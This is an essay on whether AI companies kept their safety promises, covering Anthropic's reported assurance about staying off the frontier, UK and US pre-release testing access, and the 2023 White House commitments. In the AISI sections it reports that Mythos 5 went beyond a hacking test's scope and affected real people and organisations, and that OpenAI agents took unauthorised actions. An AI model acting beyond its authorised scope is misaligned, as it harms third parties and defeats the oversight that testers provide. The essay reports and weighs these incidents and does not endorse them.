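The policy works differently from the reported assurance. Under Gwern's version of the assurance, Anthropic may release a model similar to one a rival has already released. The policy, as quoted in the comments on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, does not allow Anthropic's language models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models do. A company could follow both rules by never releasing a model that was dangerous or better than all its rivals' models. So publishing the policy did not by itself cancel an earlier assurance. If Anthropic meant it to, it should have said so. Critics complained that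 the policy could be read either way.

Amodei himself argued that safety research needs frontier models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he gave the example of debate, a method in which two models argue and a person judges between them. Researchers had proposed it in 2018, but it works only if the models argue coherently enough for the judge to follow, which takes a model at the frontier or beyond. He also hoped for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's safety practices put pressure on others to copy them. Both are reasons to train frontier models, and the hope of influencing rivals is also a reason to compete with them, but it does not require selling the best model before anyone else does.

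The closest thing to a direct denial is a second-hand report from June 2024, when a commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The company reportedly said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. The commenter did not identify who answered, and the reported answer leaves open whether Anthropic had ever had such a policy. Stein-Perlman wrote the same month that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound by what Moskovitz had heard, but was disappointed that it had not clarified its commitments.

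### Anthropic's conduct in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that "our commitments have held up pretty well". He was talking about how Anthropic had set an example that other companies followed, and the interviewer took him to mean the Responsible Scaling Policy. He was apparently counting written commitments. If he had ever regarded the private assurances as commitments, the remark was surprising a year after the Claude 3 dispute.

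By 2026 Amodei no longer described Anthropic as a company that stayed near the front. In an interview with the journalist Emily Chang, posted that June and summarised in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that model quality was the key to competition and that Anthropic was "very far ahead". A chief executive has reasons to exaggerate, but a company that sells only its second-best models cannot be far ahead on the quality of its products. If Anthropic had promised to hold back its best models from customers, it was no longer keeping that promise, even in the looser version that Moskovitz described.

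The same conduct breaks no promise about training, since there is no good evidence that Anthropic made one. As for the race, competing to have the best model gives rivals a reason to hurry, but Anthropic can still argue that they would have hurried anyway. Anthropic has also shown interest in a joint slowdown. Developments Today's *Anthropic raises the brakes without slamming them*, a second-hand account from June 2026, reports that Anthropic compared slowing AI progress to Cold War disarmament, without directly calling for a pause. In 2023, Amodei had said that he supported decisions by companies or governments not to scale as fast as they could. A company can support a joint slowdown and still race until one is agreed, so this support is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was keeping an assurance to hold back on its own.

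### What an outsider can establish

Gwern's and Moskovitz's accounts are good evidence of what they believed after talking to Amodei, but weaker evidence of what he said, because neither quotes him. He may have described a plan he expected to follow that they took as a promise. He may also have attached conditions that they forgot or did not think worth repeating. Gwern's account came about sixteen months after the conversation, when Moskovitz's was already under discussion, so the two are not entirely independent. Notes or messages from the time would be stronger evidence than another recollection.

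Hubinger's evidence is limited in a different way, because he cannot know what Amodei told an investor in private. The senior staff he talked to would probably have mentioned a company-wide rule if Anthropic had adopted one, but they might never have heard about any reassurance meant for one important investor.

An unwritten assurance also cannot be formally revised, because there is no text to revise. Anthropic could change its mind without leaving any trace, and people who had relied on the assurance would find out only when a new model appeared. The dispute over what companies promised the UK government similarly depends on whose account of an agreement to believe.

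On this evidence, Amodei probably led at least two people to expect that Anthropic would not release models well ahead of its competitors'. An outsider cannot establish whether he promised this. If he did, the promise lapsed by 2026 at the latest, and possibly with the release of Claude 3 in March 2024.

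## Pre-release access for government safety institutes

Britain's claim to test AI models before their release stems from a meeting in the cabinet room at 10 Downing Street in May 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his officials met Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got each of the three to agree to give his government pre-release access to their latest models, so that a new task force could test them for dangers. The task force became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023.

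### "Early or priority access"

Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced on 12 June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The "or" makes the commitment ambiguous, because early access would presumably precede public release, whereas priority access might only mean being first in the queue on launch day. Sunak didn't say which models the companies would share, how long before release, or in what form. A week later, *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023), published by the technology site TNW (The Next Web), noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

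TIME reported that the UK government had negotiated the pledge's wording with the companies but not the technical details, so a small team in Downing Street had to work out what the wording meant. The government first asked for the model weights, which would have allowed a much deeper study than a chat interface. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite requests from others, including undemocratic ones. Officials dropped the request once it became clear that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind, and they privately conceded that they should never have asked.

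Testing models on the companies' own computers raised another problem, because company staff could watch the tests and might adjust a model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log AISI's tests or ask testers to identify themselves, and AISI agreed to keep classified information out of its prompts. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can give detailed experimental advice about one can do the same for the other.

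### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, delivered at Bletchley Park, Sunak (2023) announced "a landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

The document behind the speech is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, meaning the host's account of what a meeting concluded. It lists eleven government participants, counting the European Union, and nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of next-generation models. They acknowledged that developers are responsible for devising and carrying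 out safety tests, and that governments have a growing role in seeing that outsiders also test models before and after deployment. They expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice.

In the statement, no company agrees to give AISI a model. The passage on outside testing also limits each government's role to models "developed within their countries". Most of the nine companies are American, so a literal reading could make testing their models mainly the US government's job. The statement adds that other governments still have a duty to protect their own citizens from models deployed in their countries, which gives Britain an interest in the tests but no right to the models.

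The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, was bolder, saying that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan". It included statements from Hassabis and Amodei. Both praised the new institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned handing over a model.

Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, gave the most specific account six days later at a House of Commons hearing, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said all nine companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. When Dawn Butler, an MP, asked whether the companies had promised full access, Clifford said she could read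 in the statement that they had agreed to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing, but the statement contains no such line.

Clifford told the MPs that the agreement was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also said the government was negotiating separate access agreements with the three companies from the June announcement, and called these "very complex documents". If a precise written promise exists, it is most likely in those agreements.

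People who investigated in 2024 disagreed about whether companies had promised pre-release access at all. Sceptics found no commitment by any company in the chair's statement and suspected that Sunak had overstated his success. They also worried that companies would take their real promises less seriously if critics held them to promises they hadn't made. The other side pointed to Sunak's summit speech, the press release, and the companies' replies when reporters asked why they weren't sharing models. The companies complained about practical difficulties but did not deny having agreed. This suggests that they had agreed, though a company negotiating with a government has good reason not to contradict the prime minister in public.

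The June pledge is better supported than the November one. Three named companies promised access of some kind, in wording the government had negotiated with them. The November agreement covered more companies, but its text supports only a promise to collaborate. The only evidence that Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI promised more is what Sunak and Clifford said. AISI itself used the weaker wording in its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, writing that leading companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations".

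Even the June wording doesn't cover "all models", so releasing one model without first giving AISI access doesn't clearly break the pledge, though doing so habitually does.

### The first tests

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were unhappy with the terms. According to Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, they asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* listed Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies asking, and noted that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, defended the approach. These complaints are mild evidence that the companies had made a pledge, since companies that had agreed to nothing would have had less reason to ask how long the tests would take.

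The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, reported the same month that it had begun testing advanced systems before deployment. By May it could cite one such test, of a frontier model it did not name. Three people later told TIME that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, and two of them said the tests had found no significant new risks. Gemini Ultra may well be the unnamed model.

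In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and that, according to four people close to the matter, neither had let AISI test them. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without a pre-release test by AISI. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with AISI on how such tests might work, but called them "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected to the arrangement. He said AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and "our principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

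Clegg's position was hard to reconcile with Sunak's speech, but it fit the chair's statement fairly well. The statement gave each government a role in testing models developed in its own country, and Meta developed its models in the United States.

The reports worried MPs on the committee that had questioned Clifford. They asked the government to say which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, whether developers had made or refused changes, and which models it had failed to get. They also wanted any company that had refused access to be named, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee was careful to write that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. Sunak, who had obtained the companies' promises, lost power that summer and could no longer insist on them.

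Access improved anyway, and by January 2025 AISI had tested sixteen models, TIME reported. They included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AISI tested before release, according to the companies' launch documents. The trouble in early 2024 looks at least partly like the slow start of a new institution. AISI had only 23 technical researchers that February and was still working out its tests while the companies were finishing their models.

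In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These set up a framework for the US institute, now CAISI, to receive "major new models from each company prior to and following their public release". This wording is clearer than "early or priority access" because it specifies access before release, but it leaves open which models count as "major". *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) noted that the memoranda are not legally binding.

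The US institute planned to work closely with AISI on its feedback to the companies. But Altman's comment on the deal, quoted in SC Magazine, suggested that he preferred the US institute. He thought it important that pre-release testing happen "at the national level", and added that the US needed to continue to lead.

### Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro after its release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. That August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter to the company, mainly about the model's late and thin safety report. They also complained that Google wouldn't confirm whether AISI had tested the model. Google replied that AISI was among the outside bodies that tested its models for safety, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

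Most people would take Google's first statement to mean that AISI had tested the model before its public release. Google later told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after release. Both statements can be true, and the first shows why the date of a test matters as much as whether it took place. AISI must have known the timing all along, but the public learned it only five months later, after an open letter and a reporter's question.

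Google called its March release a preview and may not have considered it a launch. The lawmakers had anticipated this defence and asked the company to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. Their definition seems right for this purpose, because a preview that anyone can use carries most of the risks of a finished product.

The lapse, if it was one, did not last. A parliamentary question in January 2026 assumed that Google had shared its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister declined to say, writing that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it can test because of commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, 2026). MPs had requested this sort of information in 2024.

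### Mythos, and Washington's new rules

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to a New York Times article that The Star reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

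The access arrangement probably reached its high point in May. According to Westminster Brief, the government told Parliament that month that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including Mythos. "Engaged with" is looser than "tested", but the government could now make the claim without anyone contradicting it.

TNW's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary pre-release review, with no penalty for companies that decline. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", give officials access for up to 30 days before the planned release, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. An earlier draft, which Trump rejected in May, would have made the review mandatory and set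 it at 90 days. TNW names Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies already testing models with CAISI before release, so the American arrangement had by then grown well beyond the two companies it included in 2024.

In the same month, the US government temporarily restricted exports of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cutting off users abroad. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

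### Why didn't AISI get Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the first Mythos. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before the release, though comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision.

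Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models, as did Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. But according to Politico, Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 without an AISI test. The broader claim that no major model from any company had ever skipped AISI testing before launch is even harder to defend after Gemini 2.5 Pro. The change in September was that Anthropic stopped giving AISI the pre-release access it had been providing.

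British officials reportedly feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected this to continue because Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. To Washington, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride called any UK strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

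A narrower explanation is that Anthropic was temporarily withholding this model from everyone outside the United States. *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* (Oral, 2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, said that access was limited for now to selected US organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, although it had begun testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. This explanation would make the decision less of a snub to AISI, but it leaves open whether Anthropic chose the limit or the US government wanted it. The June export controls show that the US government was willing to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, but they are not evidence that it did so again with Mythos 5.1.

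The timing suggests a third possibility, that Anthropic was annoyed. On 4 August AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of a hacking test and affected real people and organisations. But AISI had caught OpenAI's agents taking unauthorised actions too, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6 Astra to test before that model's public release, about a week before the Mythos 5.1 story broke. In October Anthropic published its own study of the August incident alongside an independent report on AISI's website, so any quarrel did not end their working relationship.

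The British government offered no criticism. A spokesperson said AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and mentioned the GPT-6 Astra test. TNW suggested that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy. Early signs pointed to a policy. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. That month, both companies also signed Trump's voluntary accord on frontier AI.

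It is unclear whether AISI had pre-release access to the Anthropic models that followed later in the autumn. Narayan still refuses to comment on individual models, so outsiders will probably have to learn this from the companies or a leak.

| Model | Institute | Access before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | AISI | Yes | TIME |
| Claude 3 | AISI | No | Politico |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AISI | Yes | TIME |
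| o1 | AISI | Yes | TIME |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AISI | No | TIME |
| Gemini 3 | AISI | Yes, according to the question put to the minister | Narayan |
| Mythos preview | AISI | Yes | Westminster Brief |
| Mythos 5 | AISI | Unknown | TNW |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Yes | TNW |
| Mythos 5.1 | AISI | No | TNW |
| Mythos 5.1 | CAISI | Unknown; "comparable US organisations" had access | TNW |

Google and Anthropic have each given pre-release access for some models and not for others, with no consistent pattern. A promise of access applies to every new model, so a company can skip one test and return for the next without having to announce a change. OpenAI's promise of compute, by contrast, could lapse only once, when the company closed the team that was relying on it. On this record, neither Google nor Anthropic had abandoned the June 2023 pledge by the summer of 2026. If the reports of 25 September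 are right, Anthropic's pledge had lapsed by the end of that month, and OpenAI's may have been about to lapse.

There is much less evidence about Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. Meta had not shared its spring 2024 model with AISI when Politico asked, and Microsoft and xAI have tested models with CAISI. The government claimed that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies, which may include some of these six, but it did not name the companies.

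### Early access can still be shallow

A "yes" in the table means only that AISI had some version of the model for some time before release. How much AISI could learn depended on the terms of access.

Neither the June 2023 wording nor the Bletchley statement sets a minimum period for testing, and the American order sets only a maximum ("up to 30 days"). Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before release, when it had no serious competitor, and that he expected commercial pressure to make this much harder to repeat. Some tests take little time. In the spring of 2026, AISI's testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Others must be repeated to give a reliable result. If the Mythos preview's true success rate on the simulated network attack is three in ten, testers with time for only two attempts would see both fail about half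 the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and might report that it couldn't complete the attack. Testers also need time after they find a weakness, because the company has to fix it and someone has to check the fix.

Which version of a model governments test matters at least as much. Clifford's principle in 2023 was that governments should test a model in whatever form the public would get it: through a chat window if the company sells a chatbot, with further training if customers can train it, and with the full weights if anyone can download them. This is reasonable as a minimum, but a chatbot that refuses to help make a bioweapon may still be capable of it, and its refusals can hide that capability from testers as well as users. Someone who later gets around the safeguards could use any such capability.

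Companies have sometimes given AISI more than this minimum. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" variants, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, and let the testers see the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for safety. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities with this access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI also tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. With those safeguards off and internet access on, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. This was a serious failure of containment, and AISI no longer routinely allows internet access in such tests, but it also revealed behaviour that a test limited to a chat window would have missed.

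Companies still don't tell AISI how they train their leading models, and they have never given it the weights. Irving told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out all risks, and that with the access AISI had, only the companies could run some of the necessary experiments. He left open the possibility that AISI would ask for the weights again.

Companies mostly decide what to do with the findings. In 2024 they asked what AISI would do if it found a fault, and nothing in the June wording or the Bletchley statement obliges them to delay a release or make a repair. They often make repairs anyway. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In a 2026 answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*), the government said AISI had tested more than 30 models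 and its findings had led to "tangible changes" before deployment. Companies have more interest in fixing a flaw that a hacker could use against their customers than in hearing that a finished model is too dangerous to sell. No company is publicly known to have held back a release because AISI asked.

Outsiders can rarely judge for themselves, because AISI often doesn't disclose its results or whether the company acted on them. It cites security and intellectual property. Another reason may be its dependence on the companies' goodwill, which Irving told TIME was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". In August 2026, a month before the Mythos 5.1 report, Narayan defended the voluntary regime but would not rule out replacing it with a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

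## The 2023 White House commitments and what became of them

The promises of access that Sunak obtained are recorded mostly in speeches, while President Biden's administration got its promises in writing. In July 2023 it published *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text that the first companies had agreed to. Nobody disputes that these pledges exist, but people can still disagree about which models they cover, how long they last and whether they still applied after the administration left office.

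### The eight commitments

The text groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies promised to red-team their models, meaning that staff and outside experts would attack a model to find out what harm it could do. They also promised to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

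On security, the companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees, and to offer outsiders bounties or prizes for reporting flaws.

The other four commitments concern trust. The companies promised to develop watermarks or similar ways to tell whether a picture, video or recording is AI-generated, and to publish reports on what their models can and can't do and what people should and shouldn't use them for. They also promised to prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and to build AI systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

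Some of the commitments are much firmer than others. The companies "commit to" red-teaming but only "work toward" sharing information. None of the eight commitments has a deadline. The watermarking promise covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark, so a company could delay developing one for years without clearly breaking the promise.

Critics who quote the introduction to the White House commitments can overstate what companies promised. The introduction describes a duty to test AI systems and make the results public. The commitment itself requires reports only on significant new releases, and it lets a company leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

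Sixteen companies signed the commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. That September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

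### Which models were covered?

Five of the commitments, on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarking and public reports, refer to particular models or systems. In the July text, these five apply only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The commitments therefore did not require the companies to red-team, or publish safety reports on, anything they were already selling when they signed.

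Which later models the commitments cover depends on what "current" means. If it means the frontier of July 2023, they cover almost every important model released since. If it means the frontier on the day a new model comes out, they cover only a model that beats everyone else's, and a company in second place has no obligations.

The September signatories' version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This made sense because few of the new signatories were competing with GPT-4, so the July wording would have required very little of them. But the September version kept the word "current", with the same ambiguity.

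The difference is easiest to see with three imaginary new models, all of them more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023.

| New model | July text, bar fixed in July 2023 | July text, bar moves with the industry | September text, bar moves with the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than any model yet built | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The company's best so far, but behind a rival's | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
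| A cheaper model, weaker than the company's best | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Whether the commitments covered Claude 3 could depend on whether the bar was fixed or moving. Anthropic was in the first group of signatories, and its largest Claude 3 model beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks, so the commitments covered it if the bar was fixed. If the bar rose with newer models, the answer depends on whether GPT-4 Turbo was better, which was disputed at the time. A company that sold only models weaker than the best available, as Gwern believed Anthropic would, might then never have had a covered model.

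The July text is better read as setting a fixed bar. Naming five existing models would be a strange way to describe a moving frontier, and a moving bar would exempt every model but the leading one, which makes little sense for a safety promise. But the text doesn't define "overall more powerful" or appoint anyone to judge it, so in practice each company would decide for itself whether a model qualified.

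The September wording has another gap because it compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", not the best it has released. If that standard rises whenever the company builds a stronger model, the company can keep its strongest model private and release a weaker one that the commitments on red-teaming and reporting don't cover. This gap may have seemed minor in 2023, but by 2026 Anthropic had held back its strongest model, Mythos, while selling others.

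It is unclear whether the September text also changed the first seven companies' commitments. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" when the second group joined, which could mean that the scope changed for every company. But the first seven had already signed a different text, so it seems safer to hold each group to the text it signed. Apple presumably signed the later one. In their review, Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model, which avoids most of these problems but doesn't settle them.

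### When do the commitments end?

In both versions, the companies meant to keep the commitments until governments had regulated "substantially the same issues". Two laws passed since then could plausibly count. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, in September 2025.

As passed, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. It also has rules on labelling AI-generated content. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Together, the laws cover much of what the companies promised in 2023.

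Whether either law ends the commitments depends first on whose regulations count, which the text doesn't specify. The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation, and the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) described them as a stopgap while Congress worked on laws. This suggests the drafters had federal rules in mind. If so, the commitments were still in effect in 2026, when federal arrangements for frontier models remained voluntary.

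There is a case that foreign regulations, such as the EU AI Act, could also end the commitments. The administration consulted twenty other governments about the commitments and wanted an international code of conduct to follow. The EU was already negotiating the AI Act when the first seven companies signed, so the drafters could easily have written "federal regulations" if they wanted to exclude it. But if any government's rules count, one small country could pass a law and release American companies from a promise to their own president, which would be an odd result.

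The phrase "the same issues" is also loose because it refers to a law's subject, not to how much the law requires. A law on the security of model weights could therefore replace the pledge on that subject even if it required less than the pledge did.

SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models. According to Wang and colleagues, several of the September signatories largely don't develop models at all. On a literal reading, the law could release such a company from its pledge when it comes into force, without imposing any requirements on that company.

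Neither law covers all eight commitments; for instance, neither requires a company to pay outsiders for finding flaws or to work on cancer. If the commitments end together, a company could claim that a law on half of them had released it from the rest. It seems fairer to let each one end when a law covers its subject, since a rule about safety reports is no reason to stop offering bounties. On that view, the clause matters most for the commitments that legislators have ignored, because where the law is strong, the company has to do much the same thing anyway.

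The Biden administration evidently didn't think its October 2023 executive order on AI replaced the commitments. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), the order "built on" them, and Apple signed them nine months after Biden issued it. But Wang and colleagues class the order with the AI Act as a mandatory measure, so a company could argue that it had already replaced some of the commitments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The clause doesn't cover a regulation that is later revoked, so on this argument the company would have been free of both.

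### After Biden left office

The commitments never had a monitoring body. The Associated Press reported on the first day that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In the same article, James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

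The closest thing to enforcement was the administration's statement in the July 2023 announcement, quoted by Wang and colleagues, that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The matching passage in September omitted even this. Reporters and academics were left to check whether the companies had kept their commitments. On the first anniversary, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied.

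Trump's revocation of the executive order did not cancel the commitments, because they were the companies' own statements and only the companies could withdraw them. Wang and colleagues also write that the commitments "were not undone". But the officials who had asked for them had left office.

In late 2024, the news site FedScoop asked the signatories whether they would continue with their commitments, and only some said they would. People of Color in Tech also reported that a number of companies had confirmed after the election that their commitments stood. The companies that didn't answer had not thereby withdrawn theirs. A company waiting for a new administration has good reason not to comment publicly on its agreement with the old one.

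Companies had more reason to keep quiet about some commitments than others. Soon after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed one that called for AI "free from ideological bias". Several technology companies were by then removing language about diversity from their websites. A company that kept studying discrimination in its models, as it had promised in 2023, might well have preferred not to publicize the work. Companies were therefore likely to stop mentioning the commitment on bias whether or not they kept it.

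### The page that Anthropic took down

In March 2025, about six weeks after Trump took office, the Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. The timing made the removal look like a political decision. According to People of Color in Tech, the missing text included promises to share information about AI risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination. It had been on a page that Anthropic set up to track its voluntary commitments and later renamed the Transparency Hub.

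Jack Clark wrote in reply to the Midas Project's posts on X, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion." He added that Anthropic was working on a fix and continued to follow the commitments. People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal had been unintentional. The words it quotes don't quite establish that, since a company can delete a page deliberately without changing its conduct.

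Anthropic left up its commitments on AI-generated sexual images, which the Biden White House had also brokered in 2024. This counts against the political explanation, because a company trying to hide its dealings with Biden would probably have removed those too. But Anthropic may have removed only the parts most likely to annoy the new administration, such as research on discrimination.

Either way, this was not a lapse. Clark said within days that the pledge stood, and nobody showed that Anthropic had stopped carrying it out. The Midas Project could catch the deletion only because Anthropic had published a detailed page. Wang and colleagues praised that page as an example for other companies because it listed each commitment beside the actions that Anthropic counted towards it. A company that had never posted such a list could have abandoned the commitments without leaving a deletion for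 anyone to notice.

### Who has reported since?

Wang and colleagues found that eight of the sixteen signatories had published something about their conduct under the commitments. These were all seven of the July 2023 group and Salesforce, the only one of the nine later signatories to do so. Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with what the eight said about themselves.

The search for statements stopped at the end of 2024. Apart from one undated Google page, the statements listed all come from 2023 or 2024, when the administration that had asked for the commitments was still in office. OpenAI reported on its voluntary commitments in February 2025, but for the Paris AI summit rather than the White House.

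Anthropic has continued to report, and its page, updated in July 2026, covers nearly everything in the 2023 text. The company describes red-teaming by its own staff and outsiders, information-sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, controls that require two people for access to models, and bounties for reporting flaws. It also describes its system cards and its research on discrimination. On watermarking, it says mainly that it is following the technology and preparing to comply with the law.

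But the page is now arranged by theme, with a note under most themes naming the related commitments. These notes mention the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and the White House pledge on sexual images, but not the 2023 White House commitments. The notes are separate from the page's full list of commitments, so the omission doesn't show that Anthropic has dropped them. However, readers who want to check the company's conduct against the 2023 promises must match the two themselves.

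### Lapsed or absorbed?

The pledges arguably lapsed when Biden left office. The companies had made them to his administration, which had promised to keep reminding them, and no one took over that job. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, all signatories from 2023, were among the companies that agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the framework's terms were not public. The joint accord with Trump followed a month later. If either side had still been relying on the 2023 text, there would have been less need to negotiate new agreements.

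The new agreements did not formally end the 2023 commitments, which were to last until "regulations" on the same issues took effect. The new agreements cover some of the same subjects, but they are voluntary, so they are not regulations.

The other reading is that companies and legislators absorbed the commitments into later pledges and policy. The document signed by the first seven companies described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Biden's order built on them, and the Seoul pledges came the next year. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president of public policy at Amazon, said in 2024 that the commitments had "really served as a foundation" for work with governments, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Others told Transformer that voluntary commitments let policymakers see a prototype of a rule before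 writing it into law.

Anthropic's documents give this reading some support. In December 2025 the company published a compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, which covers several subjects of its 2023 commitments, including dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which it says may go beyond the law, so at Anthropic, at least, the new legal duties did not simply replace the voluntary ones.

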